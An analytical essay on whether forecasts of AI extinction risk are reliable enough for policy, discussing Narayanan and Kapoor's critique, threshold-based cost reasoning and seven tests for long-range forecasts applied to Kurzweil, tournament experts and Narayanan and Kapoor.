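*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too poorly supported for governments to use. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable cases and no reliable theory, so they rely on judgement.

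Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of it happening by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave and found no quantitative models behind them, and mostly things that an ordinary person might say when discussing superintelligent AI.

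A forecaster's record can't show whether their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. For an event with a true probability of one in a million, the second forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high but adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two forecasters apart would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting.

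Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", so those who want to restrict AI have to justify their estimates. This is a claim about legitimate government, and Bayes' theorem can't settle it. Someone could believe that the risk is 5% and still think that a government needs better evidence before banning a technology.

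In a comment on the essay, Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Fire insurance would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because it is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible.

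*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that people who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Forecasters add that words such as "negligible" are also estimates, but less clear than numbers. They think changes in a group's forecast can be informative even if the probability itself is doubtful. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. But they were following troop movements and daily news, and there is no similar flow of evidence about human extinction.

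A decision often depends only on whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a $1 billion safety programme would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. On expected costs alone, the programme is worth the money if that chance is above 0.2%, so people who put it at 0.4% and 3% can both support the programme. If the programme cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and they would disagree.

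Governments can therefore adopt cheap measures that are justified at nearly any estimate in the debate, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, without settling which estimate is right. The case for expensive measures depends on the estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt. The calculation also assumes that the programme would halve the risk, but a forecast of the risk is not evidence of how much any policy would reduce it.

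### Seven tests

The disputes over evidence, together with the failures of past forecasts, suggest seven tests for a long-range forecast.

1. The wording lets a neutral judge decide whether the forecast came true, and the event is important enough to matter.
2. The forecaster gives a probability, so that others can check calibration.
3. Someone has run a hindcast of the method on cases that include trends that stopped and technologies that failed.
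4. The forecaster names a baseline that the forecast is supposed to beat.
5. The forecaster treats possibility, timing, spread and consequences as separate claims.
6. Readers can see what the forecaster stands to gain from being believed.
7. The forecaster publishes each revision with its date and reasons, and leaves the old versions available.

The two parts of the first test often conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters gave this a 96% chance, and both agreed. But the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor thought a "yes" would mean little for policy.

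A vague forecast can fail most of these tests and still come true, because the tests measure how well other people can check a forecast, not how likely it is to be true. But when a forecast fails them, readers have less reason to rely on the forecaster and have to rely more on their own prior estimate.

### Three forecasts tested

The table applies the tests to an optimistic forecast, an alarming one and a sceptical one. Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in a singularity in the mid-2040s. The median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

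| Test | Kurzweil | Tournament experts | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolvable wording | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Stated probability | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Hindcast | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Baseline | Fails | Partly | Fails |
| Four claims kept separate | Fails | Partly | Passes |
| Visible interests | Passes | Partly | Passes |
| Record of revisions | Partly | Partly | Partly |

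Kurzweil gives a rough date for the merging of human and machine intelligence, but two judges could easily disagree about whether it had happened. He also calls the singularity our "destiny", which implies a probability of 100%. His law of accelerating returns covers everything from the first chemical structures to future computers, and he chose its milestones with hindsight. According to Fisher and Severini, when Modis objected that growth levels off, Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about how long this would take. He could use the same reply to defend the law after almost any slowdown.

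Kurzweil also moves from faster computers to longer lives without treating how technology spreads and what consequences it has as separate problems. Amodei is more careful about this, since he counts his compressed century of progress in biology only from the arrival of powerful AI. Kurzweil's interests are easy to see, because he sells books about the singularity and has worked for Google. He has kept some of his dates for decades and has publicly graded his old predictions, though much more generously than others have.

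In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they agreed on written rules. This forecast is far better than his longer-range ones because it will have a clear result, though it concerns a capability and will not show whether society has been transformed.

The tournament's forecast has the clearest wording and states a probability. But if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast, and if it didn't, a forecast of 3% would score almost the same as one of 0.38%. The experts relied mostly on judgement and discussion, a method nobody has tested on comparable events. The organisers compared the experts' short-range forecasts with simple baselines, but they could compare the extinction forecasts only with other people's opinions.

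Participants also forecast the arrival of advanced AI and its economic effects, so readers can examine some steps separately, though a few answers contradicted each other. Many of the experts study the risks they were estimating, which gives them relevant knowledge but also a professional interest. The organisers reported the forecasts of experts and superforecasters separately, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise them for publishing the participants' reasons. The record shows how opinions moved during the tournament, but not what the same people think now.

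Narayanan and Kapoor do best at separating the claims, because they treat each step from better AI methods to changed organisations separately. However, their forecast of "decades" could mean twenty years or eighty, and they give no probability. Their comparison with electricity and computers relies on a few technologies that succeeded, and nobody has tested it against how fast other technologies spread. Their forecast that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025 can't beat a baseline of no change, because it makes the same prediction.

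The interests of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are fairly visible, since they publish under their own names, have written a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and explain their views in a public newsletter. But they have said that no single new model should change anyone's mind, and have given few signs of what would change their own views.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a sceptical forecast that is easier to test. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. Fisher and Severini note that he deliberately looked no further ahead, because he doubted that anyone could forecast AI's longer-term effects on research. He gave a number and a date, and stated separately how many tasks AI could affect and how many firms would find it profitable to automate. In 2034 economists will still have to decide how much of any rise in productivity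 came from AI, but a gain of 5% or 10% would be hard to reconcile with his forecast.
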